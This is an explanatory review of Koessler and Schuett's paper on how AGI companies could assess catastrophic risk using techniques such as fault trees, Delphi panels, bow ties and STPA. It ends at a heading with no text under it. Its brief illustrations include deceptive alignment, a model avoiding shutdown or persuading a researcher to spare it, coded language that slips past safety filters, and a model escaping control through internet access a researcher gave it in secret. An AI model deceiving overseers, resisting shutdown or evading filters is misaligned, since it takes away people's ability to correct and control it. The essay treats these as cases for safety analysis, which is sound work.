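# Koessler and Schuett's "Risk assessment at AGI companies" (2023)

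## The paper and how it chose ten techniques

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) is a review paper by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers methods that banks, airlines, nuclear operators and biology laboratories use to find and weigh dangers, and suggests how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could use them. Koessler worked on it during GovAI's 2023 winter fellowship, and the paper came out that July.

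"Risk assessment at AGI companies" is about how these companies should assess catastrophic risks. Koessler and Schuett define an AGI company as one with the stated goal of building AI that matches or beats people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and they name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They define catastrophic risk loosely, as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, severe disruption of the global order or human extinction. In a survey that Schuett and others ran the same year, 98% of 51 experts agreed that AGI companies should assess these risks before deploying a model, and 94% that they should do so before training one.

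Koessler and Schuett expect risk managers in other industries to find the techniques they chose obvious, and they say the techniques will not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI. They argue only that AGI companies "should not skip the straightforward step" of looking at what other industries do. They developed no new techniques and left out those made specifically for AI, most notably dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. They want companies to run those evaluations as well.

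### Three steps, from two standards

The paper takes its structure from two international standards. In one of them, ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Deciding what to do about a risk is a separate stage called treatment.

Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the paper, that a company is about to release a model that is good at chemistry. In identification, staff record that a poisoner might use it. In analysis, they work out what a poisoner would need, where the model would help, how likely an attack is and how well the existing controls would stop it. Controls, or safeguards, are measures meant to make the bad event less likely or less harmful. Evaluation compares the result with the company's risk tolerance, the level of risk it is prepared to bear. If the risk is too high,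 the company might strengthen a filter, which is part of the next step, treatment.

The other standard, IEC 31010, summarises a range of techniques and helps people choose among them. The International Electrotechnical Commission published it jointly with ISO (IEC, 2019). Neither standard is about AI. ISO describes ISO 31000 as suitable for organisations of any size or sector. It offers the standard as guidance, and organisations cannot be certified as following it.

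ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that such a general standard fits AI poorly, because the harm may fall on society at large and not on the developer. Koessler and Schuett had borrowed ISO's three steps but largely avoided this problem by defining risk as the possibility that an undesired event will occur and making harm to society their first test for choosing techniques.

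### From more than 100 techniques to ten

Koessler and Schuett began with the list of techniques in IEC 31010:2019, then searched guidelines and textbooks from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biolabs and consulted risk management experts. They found more than 100 techniques, though IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones.

Koessler and Schuett shortened the list on four grounds. They excluded techniques that do not apply to societal harm, such as business impact analysis, which identifies the processes a firm cannot do without. They also excluded techniques that do not account for rare disasters. Value at risk, which measures how much a portfolio could lose under normal market conditions, fails both tests. They dropped techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks because they saw no routine task at an AGI company that an employee could botch badly enough to cause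 a catastrophe. Finally, they dropped many techniques that engineers had developed to assess hardware.

The last two exclusions are conditional. Koessler and Schuett want companies to reconsider the discarded techniques if employees come to oversee a dangerous AI system, or if one AI system has to keep another in check. Their reason for excluding hardware techniques is also weaker than it first appears. They concede that most of these techniques work on other problems too, so the exclusion depends mainly on their further claim that AI risks are too complex for such techniques.

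Among the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett favoured those that can handle complex interactions between events, that combine the views of people with different knowledge, and that give some clarity about the future. They preferred qualitative techniques because probabilities for unprecedented events are hard to estimate, but they kept some quantitative ones. Where several techniques were similar, they kept one. They also added system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which is not in the IEC catalogue, to cover complex interactions.

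An appendix gives a reason for each rejection but no scores, so two other reviewers could apply the same criteria and arrive at a somewhat different ten. These are the ones Koessler and Schuett chose, with the strength of their advice:

| Step | Technique | Advice | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Strongly recommended | Sorts risks into categories |
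| Identification | Scenario analysis | Recommended | Works forward from possible futures to their risks |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Recommended | Works back from a bad event to its causes |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Strongly recommended | Collects and pools expert judgments |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Recommended | Draws causes, consequences and their interactions |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Recommended | Sets out the controls before and after a bad event |
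| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Encouraged | Estimates how events affect one another's likelihood |
| Analysis | STPA | Encouraged | Looks for ways controls can fail to have their effect |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Strongly recommended | Ranks risks, usually by consequence and likelihood |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Encouraged | Puts standard questions to routine decisions |

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend one technique for each of the three steps. Typologies sort risks, the Delphi technique pools opinions, and matrices rank risks, but none of them models how causes combine. Other industries have long used fault trees for this, but the paper leaves them out.

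### How FMEA, fault trees and event trees work

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take each part of a system and write down how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. An extended version ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the part is the training that rewards a model for answers human reviewers approve of. The failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. This happens because the training rewards answers that trick the reviewers, and it leads the model to take harmful actions nobody asked for.

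A fault tree works backward from one disaster, called the "top event". According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 to assess the safety of a missile launch control system, and Boeing began using it for civil aircraft in 1966. Beneath the top event, analysts draw the events that could cause it and connect them with logic gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Analysts continue down to events whose probabilities they can estimate, then calculate upward. If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, while an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) for two events. Analysts can also use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that produce the disaster. If a cut set has only one member, that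 failure alone is enough to cause the disaster because no other safeguard backs it up.

Event trees work in the opposite direction, starting from an initiating event and following a series of yes-or-no questions. Touzet and colleagues begin theirs with the release of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The questions are whether anyone adapts it for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. Each route ends in an outcome, from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its answers, each conditional on the earlier answers.

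Nuclear engineers often combine an event tree, which maps the sequence of an accident, with fault trees for the safety systems that might fail along the way. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the first large-scale application to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

### What goes wrong when failures are not independent

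Koessler and Schuett reject all three for nearly the same reasons. Engineers developed them for hardware, they overlap with techniques already among the ten, and they may be too simple for catastrophes in which technical, economic and political causes interact. FMEA examines failures one at a time. Trees, they write, reduce the causes of a risk to "binary events and linear causal chains". A commercial race doesn't fit that structure, because its events aren't yes-or-no and its causes form a loop. One company cuts corners on safety, its rivals do the same to keep up, and the first company then cuts further.

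Simpler cases can go wrong too. Suppose, for illustration, that a company uses two filters to block dangerous answers, one on the user's question and one on the reply, and that each fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, both filters fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now suppose users discover a coded language that neither filter can read, and that it accounts for every failure of either filter. Both then fail together with probability 0.1, the highest possible given their individual failure rates. Each filter fails no more often than before, but the risk that both fail is ten times as large. An ordinary FMEA worksheet would miss this increase because it would list each filter in a separate row.

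A fault tree can account for coded language that beats both filters. Suppose such language appears in 5% of dangerous requests and always gets past both. If each filter's overall failure rate is still 0.1, it must fail on about 5.3% of the remaining requests. If those failures are independent, the probability that both filters fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 0.053, which is five times the probability under full independence. An ordinary fault tree gives this result if the analysts include the coded language as its own event and connect it by an OR gate to the event that both filters fail separately. The error therefore comes from assuming independence, which a fault tree doesn't require but makes very easy to do unintentionally. The tree also doesn't help analysts who never thought of the coded language.

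### The case for trees

Barrett and Baum, two researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had already recommended fault trees and event trees for AI. Their *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (2017) applied them to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more intelligent than humanity across a broad range of domains. In their simplest fault tree, catastrophe requires four things: superintelligence is physically possible, somebody builds it, it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and it acts unsafely. Some of these break down further. For example, people might build a superintelligence directly, or build a lesser AI that improves itself until it becomes one. Event trees can represent unknowns such as the year of a decisive breakthrough, by giving each year from 2015 to 2100 a probability. Since hardly any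 data exist, experts would have to supply most of the numbers, as probability distributions that analysts update when evidence arrives.

Barrett and Baum (2016) presented a more detailed model in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. It adds decisions to the fault tree, such as setting up review boards for risky projects, and shows which events each decision could influence. It contains no probabilities. Barrett and Baum also anticipated the objection that AI is too novel for established methods. They grant that losing control to a machine would be new, but argue that the risk still consists of events and conditions involving people and the technology they develop, much like other technological risks.

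That argument is right, but it shows only that one can draw the tree, not that anyone knows enough to draw it correctly. At two points Barrett and Baum could not tell which logic applied and labelled the gate "AND/OR?". One of these gates leaves open whether safety needs both measures built into an AI before launch and measures taken while it improves itself, or whether either kind is enough. If each kind fails independently with probability 0.1 (again an invented number), safety fails with probability 0.01 if either kind is enough and 0.19 if both are needed. The tree is useful for showing this nineteenfold uncertainty, but it cannot remove it.

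Koessler and Schuett criticize the 2017 chapter for giving no criteria for its choice of techniques, covering only the scenario of a single AI taking over, and being written for decision-makers in general instead of AGI companies. These criticisms are fair, but none is an argument against using trees. Although Koessler and Schuett excluded trees, they object only that trees *on their own* may be too simplistic, and they say variations could be very useful. Their ten techniques include several such variations. They describe the fishbone method as a special type of fault tree, and a bow tie diagram has a fault tree on its left side and an event tree on its right.

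The December 2025 paper by Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, explicitly brings trees back, mainly for the sake of quantification. They argue that companies need scenarios to get a comprehensive picture of risk and estimates to make decisions about trade-offs. Companies should therefore build scenarios from the start in a form that can take numbers, as trees can. Touzet and colleagues disagree here with Koessler and Schuett, who thought quantification worth attempting but gave qualitative techniques priority.

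The two sides agree about independence, though. Touzet and colleagues point out that a phisher learns from the first 100 failed attempts before making the 101st, so a model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the danger. They propose mapping the pathways with trees and then calculating with methods that allow for dependence, such as Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it.

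### Does the exclusion hold once dependence is modelled?

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply this proposal to cyberattacks. They acknowledge that trees are "less good at handling feedback, shared causes, and parameter uncertainty", so they put fragments of fault and event trees inside a Bayesian network. If an attacker's skill affects several steps of an attack, they give skill its own node that feeds into all of those steps, just as the coded language was given its own event.

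The repair is incomplete because Murray and colleagues make deliberate, openly declared simplifications that leave out some of the interactions that worried Koessler and Schuett. They advise modellers to avoid steps that introduce dependencies, and where a scenario offers several routes to success, they assume the routes are independent. They make no allowance for routes that nobody thought to include. They also don't connect the number of attackers to the chance of success, although they say that better odds would probably attract more attackers.

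There had been little further progress by September 2026, when Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts. They found no consensus on whether trees, Bayesian networks or something else best suits each class of AI risk. Most current models still assume that their parameters are independent, and the assumption is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too. Accounting for these correlations is difficult partly because there are so many of them. Five parameters have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten parameters have forty-five, and there is little data to estimate any of them. Participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile with so little data, since it can give a false sense of accuracy. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so these doubts don't come from opponents of quantification.

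On this evidence, Koessler and Schuett were right that FMEA and plain trees should not be used alone, but too quick to leave fault trees off a list meant for companies that layer their safeguards. Trees can handle shared causes once someone has identified them, but feedback is harder. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops either, so switching to them doesn't help modellers represent the commercial race unless they add a copy of each event for every time period, which multiplies the numbers they have to guess. A causal map can show the race as a loop on a single page, but it doesn't show how likely the race is to end in catastrophe.

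## Six techniques for finding risks and judging how likely they are

A company could use the Delphi technique to ask a panel of experts how likely a commercial race is to end in catastrophe. But someone first has to decide which questions are worth the panel's time. Four of the techniques that Koessler and Schuett chose can help with that, though they don't normally produce probabilities.

In scenario analysis, staff start with a few driving forces, the events or trends that will most shape the future. They combine these into scenarios, write a short story of how each could come about, and ask what risks it would create or make worse. For the AGI market, Koessler and Schuett suggest forces such as regulation and whether companies release their models openly. If each of these two can go two ways, there are four scenarios, including one with little regulation and openly available models. Koessler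 and Schuett also want companies to develop scenarios for emergencies, such as a leaked model. Staff end up with a list of risks for each scenario, and if events start to follow one of the stories, they can treat that as a warning. The main weakness is that staff have no rule for choosing the forces, and ten forces that can each go two ways would already give 1,024 combinations. There is also little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true.

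With the fishbone method, staff start from an undesired event and work backward to its causes. They write the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, draw a bone for each category of cause, and fill in causes and sub-causes by asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In one of the paper's examples, the event is a model avoiding shutdown during an evaluation, and the categories include the researchers and the evaluation process. Under "researchers", staff might write that the model could persuade one of them not to shut it down. Under "process", they might notice that nobody is watching when shifts change. If staff forget a category, they will probably miss every cause in it. The diagram also can't show feedback loops.

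Typologies and taxonomies both sort risks into categories, but people derive typologies from concepts and taxonomies from data. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so Koessler and Schuett recommend typologies for the catastrophes themselves and taxonomies for risk sources such as dangerous capabilities. To make either, staff collect the risks they already know about, sort them and look for gaps. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind made a grid of the technical reasons why an AI might have the wrong goals and the ways this could lead to catastrophe. Some cells were empty, and those are natural places to look for overlooked risks.

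Any single typology will miss something, so Koessler and Schuett ask for at least two complementary ones, plus several taxonomies for each risk source, with regular updates. This is a lot of work; Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors. Companies can now start from *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), a public database that has grown to 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Most of the risks fit into 24 categories.

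Causal mapping shows how risks are connected. A group lists events relevant to an issue, clusters similar ones, and draws arrows from each event to those it influences. The group then looks for loops and for events with many arrows. Koessler and Schuett suggest mapping how one dangerous capability makes another more likely, or how external audits would affect competition between companies. They cite Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), who mapped milestones on the way to transformative AI and identified memory as one of the abilities that may be crucial to further progress, and therefore a useful warning sign.

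### How a Delphi panel works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi technique for military purposes. An organiser sends the same questions to every expert, and each replies alone with an estimate and the reasons for it. The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons without names. The experts can revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until they agree or stop changing their minds, usually after two to four rounds. Panels range from a handful of members to more than a hundred.

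A Delphi study differs from a poll because the experts exchange reasons. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a rival will respond to a new model by releasing its own within a month. They answer 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. A pollster would simply report the median, 5%. In a Delphi study, the fifth expert explains that the rival has already finished training a similar model. If the others find this convincing, they might raise their estimates to 30% or 40%. If one of them knows that the rival has postponed its release, the fifth expert might lower their estimate instead. Nobody knows whose answer is whose, so a good reason from a junior expert is taken as seriously as one from a famous expert.

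Koessler and Schuett would use these expert panels before releasing a model, to estimate how competitors will react, and before training one, to estimate which dangerous capabilities will appear. To estimate capabilities, the experts would need to know the planned architecture, data and computing power, which a company may not want to share with outsiders even if they sign non-disclosure agreements.

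OpenAI similarly consulted professional forecasters before it released GPT-4 in 2023. They predicted, among other things, that delaying the launch would reduce competitive pressure. Koessler and Schuett suggest that a Delphi study could have added probabilities for specific reactions, such as competitors releasing similar models or raising more money.

Koessler and Schuett say that a Delphi study can take from a couple of days to months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put a typical three-round study at three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. A company that wants an answer before next month's release will have to settle for something quicker and less thorough.

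### How accurate Delphi panels have been

Koessler and Schuett call Delphi "potentially fairly accurate", mainly because of Rowe and Wright's (1999) review of earlier studies, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. The review found that Delphi groups did better than the combined answers of separate individuals in twelve studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. Compared with groups that simply discussed a question, Delphi groups did better five times, worse once, and equally well twice. The first result is hard to explain by chance. The second is weaker evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, Delphi would still do better in at least five of six comparisons, excluding ties, about 11% of the time.

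Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group methods, a finding Koessler and Schuett don't mention. Koessler and Schuett rejected one of these methods, the nominal group technique, partly because it isn't fully anonymous. In that technique, people answer alone, present their ideas, discuss them and then vote. The preference for anonymity may be sensible, but Rowe and Wright's review supports using some structured method, not Delphi in particular.

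Most of this evidence concerns known quantities and near-term forecasts. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of Delphi's long-term accuracy, by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011). Its participants considered 18 scenarios for the mental health profession in the United States over 30 years. They correctly predicted whether 14 of the scenarios would happen, and predicted the timing of those 14 to within about one to five years.

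The score of 14 out of 18 is hard to interpret because Koessler and Schuett don't say how many of the scenarios actually happened. If 14 did, someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored just as well. The timing is more impressive, since always answering "yes" wouldn't help a forecaster get it right. Still, this was one panel forecasting changes in an established profession, so it is weak evidence about forecasts of a disaster that has never happened.

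### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), is the largest recent test of the technique on AI. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed the three rounds held between September and November 2025. The questions covered the 24 categories in the database by Slattery and colleagues. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over five years. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and read the reasons given for them.

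These are the panel's average probabilities of catastrophic harm for five of the risks:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |

The panel put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more without new measures. With pragmatic measures, it put five at that level, including environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, and none fell below 5%. The panel seems to have thought that a race between companies is easier to curb than the dangers of the technology itself. But Saeri and colleagues didn't say what the pragmatic measures were, so two experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

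These alarming numbers depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. A company would be making a mistake if it compared the 22% with its tolerance for events that kill several million people.

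Adding the risks up would also be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this overall chance and warn readers not to infer it. Some categories also overlap. An attack with a bioweapon that an AI helped make could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one event could make two forecasts come true.

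Koessler and Schuett recommend a panel of outside forecasters with a strong track record. Saeri and colleagues chose AI risk specialists instead, because generalists don't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Limiting experts to their own subjects may have pushed the estimates up further.

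### From expert estimates to expected damage

The method Murray and colleagues developed at SaferAI, which puts fragments of trees inside a Bayesian network, also depends on a modified form of Delphi. The SaferAI method has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break them into parts, estimate the risk without AI, pick benchmarks that measure what an AI can do, ask experts how much an AI with a given score would change each part, and combine the answers. For a cyberattack, the parts are the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker each year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

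The experts follow the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. This is less anonymous than Delphi but lets the experts talk to each other directly. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies in between. Murray and colleagues also compromised on who should take part, by having people who know the subject make the estimates and experienced forecasters question their reasons.

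Analysts then combine the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation. They pick one expert at random, draw a random value for each part from the range that expert considers plausible, calculate the damage, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the damage estimate is.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this out on nine kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for only one kind of attack, since a single risk model can take a month of part-time work. To cover all nine kinds, the researchers had language models play the experts. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Because the estimates are multiplied together, if one expert expects 100 attackers and another 1,000, their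 estimates of the damage differ tenfold even if they agree on everything else. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans' but often gave lower figures for quantities, and they were less uncertain.

In seven of the nine cases, the modelled risk was higher with the AI available at the time. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published them so that other experts can identify the specific numbers they dispute, which is hard to do when a risk is only called "significant".

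### What agreement among experts shows

Lorenz and Fritz explain why many risk estimates are harder to check than election forecasts. The chance that a certain kind of attacker succeeds against a certain kind of target is a rate under stated assumptions, and almost any single outcome is compatible with a wide range of rates. The forecasts that Saeri's panel made have a deadline, but if 2030 ends without a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks, that won't show that a 21% estimate was wrong, because it implied a 79% chance of no catastrophe.

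Agreement among experts is no substitute for checking their estimates against outcomes, and a large panel makes agreement look more solid than it is. Averaging cancels out the mistakes that experts make separately but not the ones they share. If n experts are equally reliable and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as accurate as that of 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) independent experts. Nobody knows ρ for AI risks, but if it were 0.5, a panel of 272 would be about as accurate as two independent experts. The correlation could easily be that high among experts who have read the same papers and worry about the same scenarios, and a Delphi organiser may increase it by circulating a persuasive but mistaken argument to all of them.

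Saeri and colleagues give a confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This shows roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but the interval would be just as narrow if all of them were wrong in the same way. The panel also agreed less than its averages suggest. Most members expected "substantial" harm from a typical risk, but they differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was, which matters most here.

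Agreement in a Delphi study shows that the experts understood the question in the same way and that nobody had an argument strong enough to persuade the rest. Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi studies with panels of five simulated experts and compared them with human panels. In a study of ransomware, the simulated and human panels differed systematically. The written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous, and when Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, they got consistent estimates. A poll that didn't collect reasons would have recorded the difference as a disagreement about ransomware.

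They treat agreement between simulated and human panels only as supporting evidence, since the humans can be wrong too. On cybersecurity benchmarks, where the true answers were available, estimates from the two most advanced models they tested correlated with the actual results at 0.91 to 0.98. The simulated and human panels diverged most on long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts, where everyone was least certain. A company assessing an unprecedented catastrophe will mostly ask questions of that kind. It can still use a Delphi panel to find out what its experts believe and why, but a narrow range of answers doesn't show that they have estimated the risk accurately.

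### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis is for events that affect one another. Experts estimate how likely each event is overall, and then how likely it is given each of the other events in turn. With n events this takes n² estimates, so ten events need 100. Analysts put the estimates in a matrix and use software to check that they are consistent.

As an illustration, let A be a rival releasing a more capable model, and let B be the company cutting short its own safety tests. An expert says that P(A) = 0.3 and that B is certain if A happens, so P(B given A) = 1. The probability that both happen is then 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. B can't be less likely than A and B together, so P(B) must be at least 0.3. If the expert has also said that P(B) = 0.2, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The expert could fix this by raising P(B) to 0.3 or by lowering P(A) to 0.2, but the check doesn't show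 which is right. Consistency is a minimal requirement, but people filling in 100 cells will often fail to meet it.

Once the numbers are consistent, analysts can generate likely scenarios and change individual estimates to see which events matter most. Koessler and Schuett suggest that a company planning its strategy include events such as rivals' releases, funding rounds and the founding of new AGI companies, then test how releasing its own model would affect them. This test requires experts to estimate what a release would cause, not just which events tend to accompany it. If cheaper chips led every company to release models at about the same time, rivals' releases would be more likely whenever the company released its own model, but holding that model back wouldn't stop them.

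Cross-impact analysis is complicated and can take months, and Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of its accuracy. This helps explain why they only "encourage" it. They rejected Monte Carlo simulation as a separate technique because it neglects low-probability risks and because cross-impact analysis already includes it. But the first reason also applies to cross-impact analysis, since it usually relies on Monte Carlo simulation. They acknowledge this limitation and keep the technique anyway.

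I think the objection is aimed at the wrong target.

 

Random sampling captures rare events if analysts take enough samples. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will probably not appear in 1,000 runs, but it should appear about ten times in 100,000. Analysts still miss such events when they report only the most likely scenarios or start from estimates that leave out the extremes. Murray and colleagues have the second problem because their experts describe their uncertainty about an average, not the full range of possible attacks. Their method therefore probably underestimates the total risk if a few attacks cause most of the damage. More runs wouldn't fix this, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme cases separately.

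## Four techniques for checking safeguards and ranking risks

The probability of a catastrophe depends partly on whether the company's safeguards work. Koessler and Schuett chose bow tie analysis and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to check the safeguards. They chose checklists and risk matrices to decide which risks a company has to reduce.

### Bow tie analysis

To make a bow tie diagram, staff write an undesired event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They add preventive controls between the causes and the event to stop it from happening, and reactive controls between the event and its consequences to limit the damage.

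One of Koessler and Schuett's examples concerns customers who use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The company identifies customers by a key and limits how much they can use the model. The event in the middle is a user getting around that limit.

The left side of the diagram shows three causes: a user opens several accounts, steals keys from other people's accounts, or uses one key on several devices at once. The preventive controls are authentication, limits for each internet address, and a cap on how many devices can use a key at once. The right side shows one consequence, that the user collects enough of the model's answers to train another model. The reactive controls are automatic alerts for unusual activity, human review of customer behavior, and suspension of offending accounts.

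All three reactive controls in the diagram can stop a user from collecting more answers, but none can take back the answers the user already has. If releasing those answers would do serious harm, the company has to rely on the preventive controls on the left side.

The diagram misses interactions because each cause has its own line to the event and no lines connect the causes. A stolen key may also be in use on several devices, so two of the three causes can be part of the same incident. Controls can also fail together. If the company can't identify its users, authentication fails on the left, and suspension may fail on the right because the company can't keep a suspended user out. In fuller versions of the diagram, staff also note what could weaken each control, but the diagram still doesn't show when two controls share a weakness. Anyone who reads the controls as independent layers of protection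 will underestimate the risk, as with the two filters and the coded language.

Koessler and Schuett therefore consider bow ties unsuitable for complex problems such as competition between companies. They add that staff often end up writing down what they already knew, and that companies must keep some diagrams secret because attackers could exploit them. They still recommend the technique because it is quick and most of the other techniques don't focus on controls.

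### How STPA works

Accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, so a search for broken parts can miss their causes. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to switch off its engines as soon as it landed. Its leg sensors normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements omitted this. The software mistook these signals for a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

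STPA is meant to catch such problems. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to an aircraft. They then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For example, an aircraft could come too close to other objects on the ground if it doesn't slow down enough after landing. A wet runway may be one of the worst conditions, but it isn't a hazard in this sense because the designers can't control the weather. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as a requirement that the aircraft keep a safe distance from other objects.

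Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. In the diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes, the pilots are at the top. They supervise an automatic braking system, which controls the hydraulics that work the brakes. Commands go down the diagram, and feedback such as wheel speed goes up. The pilots can also bypass the automatic system and brake manually.

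Analysts then ask when each command, or its absence, would be dangerous. There are four kinds of unsafe control action:

| Kind | Example with automatic braking |
|---|---|
| Not giving a command | The system doesn't brake after landing |
| Giving a command | The system brakes during a normal takeoff |
| Giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The system brakes too late after landing |
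| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | The system stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Finally, analysts look for causes. For example, the wheel speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working. If the automatic system then registers the aircraft as stationary, it won't brake. In the version Koessler and Schuett quote, the signal misleads two controllers at once, so a second controller doesn't help. Analysts also look for correct commands that have no effect, such as when there is a wiring fault.

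Koessler and Schuett think STPA is probably more useful for controlling AI systems than for giving them the right goals. Before training a new model, a company could define the loss as the model escaping human control. The hazards would include the model avoiding shutdown or gaining internet access. The controllers would be engineers, researchers, managers and automatic tools, and tests during training would provide feedback. A researcher might become convinced over many conversations that the model is conscious, and secretly give it internet access to free it. Staff could include this failure in a bow tie too, but they are more likely to think of it with STPA, because they have to ask how each controller, human or not, could act unsafely.

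### Whether STPA is worth the extra work

Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with bow ties and using STPA for complex issues, because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply. They also complained in 2023 that there was no standard way to do STPA. SAE International has since published a standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which sets out the terms, steps and expected results.

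Leveson and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, make a much stronger case for it, writing that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods had found and many more, at a lower cost. Koessler and Schuett treat this as contested. They suggest that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones. In that case, they say, it should complement older methods, not replace them. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) still argues that the older tools rest on incomplete assumptions about accidents, but describes scientific comparisons with them as only "beginning".

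*Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes in the Development and Testing* (2019) applied both methods to an automated water system for a small hydroponics installation. The bow tie produced 22 preventive and seven recovery barriers, while STPA produced 204 causal factors and 94 countermeasures. The numbers of barriers and countermeasures aren't directly comparable, because the barriers were broad requirements and the countermeasures were more specific. A more significant difference is that STPA identified several hazards with no visible connection to the bow tie's barriers. Still, this was a single case, and the bow tie had the advantage of separating prevention from recovery.

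Companies could also use the two methods in the opposite order. *STPA and Bowtie risk analysis study for centralized and hierarchical control architectures* uses STPA to find dangerous scenarios involving teams of robots, then bow ties to evaluate them. This order makes more sense if a company is mainly worried about missing a hazard, because analysts have to choose a central event before they can draw a bow tie. Starting with bow ties is better for a company that already knows which events worry it and has little time.

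### Safeguards with no named owner

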